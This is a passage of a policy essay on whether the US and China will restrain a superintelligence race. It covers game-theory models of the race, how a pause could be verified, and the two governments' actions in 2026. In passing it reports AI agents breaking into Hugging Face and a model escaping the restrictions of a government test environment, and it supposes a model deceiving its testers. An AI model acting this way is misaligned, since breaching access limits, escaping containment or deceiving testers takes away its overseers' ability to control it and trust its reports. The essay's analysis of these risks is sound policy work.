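| Preemption | Both race | Fear of losing outweighs fear of catastrophe |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake |

When two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas put them in Preemption if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times, and in Safe Harmony above that. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would be worthwhile.

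Subversion is the mathematical version of the China objection. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, the formulas give subversion for costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, again with little uncertainty. Above 3.6, both states pause. So the objection is strongest if China is behind and its leaders don't think losing control would be far worse than losing the race.

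Safe Harmony depends on the questionable assumption that a state can pause and still win. When the states are equal and there is little uncertainty, a pausing state beats a racing rival about 18% of the time, and its AI is then safe, so pausing makes a catastrophe less likely for everybody. But a state that has really stopped building superintelligence can't win the race to build it. Without that 18% chance, if one state races, the risk of catastrophe is 15% whether the other races or pauses. The risk then doesn't affect the second state's choice, just as in Tan, and mutual racing is stable however bad a catastrophe would be. Trust remains possible, so the model still shows that a moratorium can last once both sides have joined it, but not that fear alone would make them join.

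*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post with a simpler model, also supports the more modest result. It finds that a mutual pause is stable at a 10% chance of doom if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% chance if doom is at least 99 times as bad. The model assumes that only the winner's AI matters. In a comment, the post's author adds that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing could become the only stable outcome.

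### Whether joining the race adds danger

A second racer probably makes matters worse even if only one AI ever arrives, because a developer with a close rival has less time to be careful. Tan's own model supports this, since the chance of a safe AI in it rises with the time spent on safety research. Tan writes that a leader who could confirm that its rival was far from deploying could put safety first. A country that visibly drops out therefore reduces the danger, if it does so early enough for the leader to use the extra time. The catastrophe drops out of a state's comparison of its options only when the state is deciding whether to deploy and its choice can no longer change the risk.

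Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add the danger of war. They assume, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Even under control, it would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a coordination game in which states race only because they expect others to.

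This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who holds both beliefs. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to shift the military balance gradually. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, also finds that risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

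Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, argued against the arms-race analogy without equations in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for TIME. She imagined a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because Bob might do so anyway, and he thinks he would be more careful than Bob. Each extra sprinter makes the ice more likely to break. The sprinter's reasoning about Bob is also an example of Tan's saviour premium.

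Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the AI race to several cities hauling wooden horses through their gates. Each city fears that its enemies will get the treasure first, but nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She argues that people who are racing may be making a mistake, so their behavior doesn't prove that racing is in their interest. That is right, but the comparison makes restraint look easier than it is, because a city can avoid the soldiers in its own horse by leaving it outside, whereas a country that doesn't build superintelligence is still at risk from one built elsewhere.

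### What each side would have to see

If the race is a coordination game, whether a state should pause depends on how confident it is that its rival will pause too. In the invented example, the confidence required falls sharply as the catastrophe gets worse, even when a second racer adds no risk. When the catastrophe's severity, C, is 2.5, a state should pause only if it is at least 94% confident that its rival will. The threshold is 27% when C is 10 and 3% when C is 100. So a terrible shared danger may not stop a race that both sides are certain is happening, but it makes racing on suspicion much harder to justify. This is the best version of Tegmark's argument that the models support, and it assumes that both governments see the danger as that large.

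Few governments would rely on a rival's fear alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that extreme shared risks have led enemies to cooperate on arms control, but that states may refuse to limit themselves if they can't trust others to do the same. To maintain a mutual pause, each side would need to know where the other's large collections of AI chips are and whether anyone is using them to train a more capable model. Each would also need some way to monitor research, because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how inspectors could check limits on research as well as on chips. Under such limits, companies could keep running their existing models but not work on more capable ones. The limits might also cover research that would help developers evade inspection, such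 as ways of spreading training across many sites.

Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on marks or special hardware to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. That would do little for a pause on superintelligence, since a civilian laboratory could build a superintelligence.

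Tegmark's allowance for tool AI makes inspection harder still, because the big data centers would stay running. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing instead of just confirming that they were off.

More information does not always make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, suppose skill varies twice as much as caution and two teams have enmity of 1. If neither team knows anything about skill, both take full precautions. If each knows its own skill, the chance of disaster is about 33%. If each also knows the other's, it is about 42%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Tan likewise expects verification to calm a race early on but to set off a "breakout" near the end, when a country that learns it is about to lose launches an unsafe system. Inspectors would ideally confirm that a rival had stopped without revealing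 how far along it had been, but the same evidence may show both.

Tan proposes two remedies to remove the reason for that last sprint. The first is liability, under which a developer would put up a deposit and lose it if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from a catastrophe to match the full harm to society. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless launches. The second is to share the prize. In the example where the loss from a catastrophe is 10, promising the loser about 45% would be enough to stop premature deployment. These remedies could work for companies under a government's authority. But no court could collect the deposit from the United States or China, and a winner as dominant as Tan assumes could refuse to share.

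A pause would also become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart it in 2040. Their computing power would keep growing during the pause, so a secret project would take less and less time. As a rough illustration, if computing power doubled every year and Parrack's estimate of how much it speeds up research held, a secret project that would take a year at the start of the pause would take about two months at the end.

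Inspectors would also face a determined opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to cheat, and it deals only with detecting violations, not with punishing them. But if a government catches its rival cheating, the rival is already racing, and the size of the catastrophe may no longer deter the government from racing too. Inspectors therefore have to detect the cheating early enough for the government to respond in some other way.

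## Whether the United States and China have held back

According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, Tegmark predicted at its technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024 that the American and Chinese governments would each adopt national safety standards like those he had proposed. He expected that they would then worry about North Korea or some other country building AGI, and would push the rest of the world to sign a treaty banning it until somebody had worked out how to control it. To explain why China's leaders would act, he said, "They like their power."

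Tegmark gave no date for his prediction, so it could still come true. But in December 2026, two years later, neither government required companies to show that they could control AGI before building it. Both had done a lot about AI by then, and some of it looks like the restraint he had in mind. That supports his argument only if a government, fearing a loss of control, gave up a capability it wanted and could have had. Censoring chatbots and keeping chips from a rival don't meet that test.

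### Elon Musk and China's "first ever" AI rules

Tegmark tells a story to show that Chinese leaders can be persuaded. He says that Elon Musk warned senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 that a superintelligence would displace the Communist Party, and that China released its first AI rules about a month later.

Musk has told the first half of the story himself. He visited China at the end of May 2023 and met several ministers. A few days later he said he had discussed the risks of AI with senior leaders there and expected China to start regulating it. In July, in a public conversation on Twitter, he told two members of Congress that he had warned the Chinese leadership that a digital superintelligence could end up running the country instead of the Party, and that this had resonated with them.

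The second half doesn't fit the dates:

| Date | Event | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms take effect | What apps show their users |
| January 2023 | Rules on synthetic media take effect | Deepfakes and how to label them |
| April 11, 2023 | Regulator publishes draft rules on generative AI | What chatbots tell the public |
| May 30 to June 1, 2023 | Musk visits China | |
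| July 13, 2023 | Regulator publishes the final rules on generative AI | What chatbots tell the public |

China already had two sets of AI rules in force when Musk arrived, and the draft of a third was seven weeks old. Tegmark must mean the final version of the third set, which came out six weeks after the visit. Officials made it looser than the draft, when they should have made it stricter if Musk had frightened them. They softened a duty to guarantee the accuracy of training data and exempted research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A laboratory could have trained a superintelligence in private without breaking these rules.

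Musk is more likely to have influenced the Chinese cabinet's plan to prepare a general AI law, which was published days after he left. But officials had probably drafted the plan before he came, and China has not passed the law. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that more than three years later a senior foreign ministry official was still saying China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

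So Musk probably gave the warning, and Chinese officials may well have taken it seriously, but there is no good reason to think it led to the rules.

### What Beijing is afraid of

Chinese officials started writing about loss of control later. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the first explicit scenario appeared in a safety framework of September 2024, prepared under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

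The strongest warning came in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

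Qing Yuan's recommendations are much milder than the warning. Governments should leave industry room to experiment, draw red lines (Qing Yuan doesn't specify where), and begin cooperating on uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing Yuan doesn't call for slowing down anywhere in the essay. Zhong Yan (2026) had been more direct on the same website in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, Zhong treated loss of control as a real danger but wrote that the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop AI. Zhong concluded from the break-in that the United States leaves too much to the market.

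Qing Yuan also wrote that these risks cross borders so easily that no country can manage them alone. This complicates Tegmark's claim that states will restrain themselves out of self-interest, because it gives Beijing a reason to negotiate but little reason to restrain itself first.

Tegmark is right that the Party worries about its power, but it worries mostly about how people will use AI. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major AI risks. The first, Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, was the threat to political and ideological security from "hostile forces" who use AI to spread rumors and stir up confrontation. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a growing danger from cyberattacks. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on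 AI and National Security*, describes a related fear that AI could produce persuasive political argument so cheaply that it undermines the Party's rule. He adds that China plans to advance on every front in AI anyway. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

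A government with these fears will want to tightly control AI companies and their users. It has no reason to stop AI from getting more capable, and a very capable AI that obeyed the Party would help with censorship. China's binding rules mostly follow this pattern. They require companies to register their models and keep forbidden content out of them.

The guidelines on AI agents that Chinese regulators issued in May 2026 come closer to what Tegmark wants. They require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behavior by an agent, and they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. But the guidelines set no level of capability at which a developer must stop, though the coming AI law might. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up legislation and set safety standards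 for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). A standard that covered development as well as release would be the best evidence yet for Tegmark's prediction.

Some prominent Chinese scientists agree with Tegmark. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University both joined the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. They appeared with Tegmark in April 2026 at a discussion convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, which Pekingnology transcribed in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could make superintelligence safe enough. Both men have influence because they served on the committee that wrote China's principles for governing AI, but they don't speak for the government.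 When Sanders asked what China was doing, Xue said it was trying to balance innovation and safety, which falls well short of a ban.

### Whether China is racing

One explanation for the lack of visible restraint is that China had little to restrain. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a New York Times podcast episode from May 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued that the two countries' goals differ so much that it is hard to call this a race. American companies are betting enormous sums on AGI. China also wants good models but puts more effort into making them cheap, spreading them through the economy and building robots as its workforce shrinks. Chan doesn't think Beijing is "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

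Chan's best evidence is that Beijing declined Nvidia's H200 chip when the Trump administration allowed its sale to China, even though it was better than any chip China could previously buy and Chinese AI companies badly wanted it. A government racing to build AGI would have bought as many as possible before Washington reversed the decision. Chan also doubts that China could hide an AGI program, because the data centers and power supply would be too big to miss.

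This shows that Beijing was not in a hurry in early 2026, but it isn't evidence of fear. Chan's explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect its own chip industry and avoid depending on the United States. A government that meant to race later, with a chip supply nobody could cut off, would do the same.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a roadmap that ends with a superintelligence able to improve itself. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie regards self-improvement as a critical path to AGI but thinks it creates new risks for human oversight. Much like some American executives, Tang describes the danger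 and keeps building AI.

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, consulted a dozen specialists and found them less sure than they used to be that China isn't pursuing AGI. One reason was a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he was devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and then borrow the results. If he is right, they are relying on others to be careful rather than being careful themselves. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, rather than through sudden advances in software, which would also make loss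 of control seem less urgent to them.

Beijing has not stopped any of this, as far as anyone can tell from outside. It also lets companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, describes an escalating "model race" and lists three leading Chinese models released this way. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came fourth among 189 models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In August K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. No regulator can recall a model once people everywhere have copies, so a government that was mainly afraid of losing control would have a strong reason to keep the weights of its best models private. (Published weights do let outsiders inspect a model, and K3 is nowhere near superintelligence,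 so the policy isn't absurd.)

Chan's view supports Tegmark on the practical question, because an American pause is less likely to let China win if Beijing isn't racing toward superintelligence. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026), who sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, expects China to slow down if the United States does. He notes that Chinese companies own an estimated 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and improve their models partly by training them on the output of American ones.

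But it undercuts Tegmark's explanation. If China isn't racing because it lacks chips or because its leaders don't believe in superintelligence, then it isn't holding back out of fear. It may speed up when it has the chips, and its leaders may change their minds. Tegmark expects that the danger would then weigh more with the Party than the possible gains, while Aschenbrenner expected the opposite. Nothing China had done by the end of 2026 shows which of them is right, because its leaders had not yet had to choose.

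### What Washington has restrained

American leaders have been much closer than China's to having to choose whether to hold back. American companies have the chips, and several say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

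A single department used existing powers to take two of the world's strongest models off the market, which is good evidence for one of Tegmark's premises, that governments can stop their own companies. It is weak evidence that officials feared losing control, because export controls are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, and Anthropic had the models back on sale 19 days later. The government was also dealing with finished models, whereas Tegmark's standards would cover development too.

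The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump in September 2026, is more relevant to loss of control. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Good auditors might notice that a company can't contain its own agents. But the accord is voluntary and does not commit anyone to stop if the auditors find a problem.

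Meanwhile, officials kept talking about winning. After the Sanders event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Sheehan told Thompson that Bessent thinks a Chinese superintelligence could wipe out America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. Sheehan added that nuclear security specialists find this hard to believe. Bessent fears a superintelligence that China controls, which gives him a reason to speed up.

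Chip policy has gone back and forth, but always in response to rivalry or trade. The Trump administration reopened sales of Nvidia chips to China, which Hyams takes as proof that it doesn't believe its own warnings. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that there were new curbs on AI chips by the time Trump met Xi in November 2026. Such restrictions slow AI development in China but not in the United States, so they aren't an example of a country holding itself back.

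The American record also makes it harder to be confident that Beijing would stop if it came to believe in superintelligence. Sheehan says that Americans have always judged each new AI development by whether it brings AGI closer, whereas China's political leaders have not. The United States has taken AGI most seriously, and it is also racing hardest to build it.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

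Tegmark expected the two governments to talk once each had put its own standards in place, but they started before then. CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

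China's account of the Shenzhen meeting is much less detailed. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the version from Xinhua, the state news agency. It has one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he says that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. It does not mention joint guardrails or an agreement on military decisions. Xinhua does report an agreement on an action plan for the wider relationship, so the omission probably means that Beijing did not regard the guardrails as settled.

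Xinhua also reported that Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI of every kind, so the wording does not signal a breakthrough for Tegmark. CBS News noted in September that, according to the White House, Xi had agreed to use the term too.

An agreement on military decisions would deal with part of the problem. At the Sanders event, Zeng said that people can lose control of AI by handing decisions over to it or by failing to notice when they need to step in. Requiring humans to take part in military decisions guards against the first, at least for weapons, but it would do nothing about a civilian laboratory whose model deceives the people testing it.

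At the same meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, saying it could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Tegmark had predicted that the United States would, by now or later, be pressing other countries to accept such rules. Xi sounded closer to Tegmark than Trump did, but he gave up nothing by asking for coordination, since China has fewer chips and would gain more than the United States if both slowed down.
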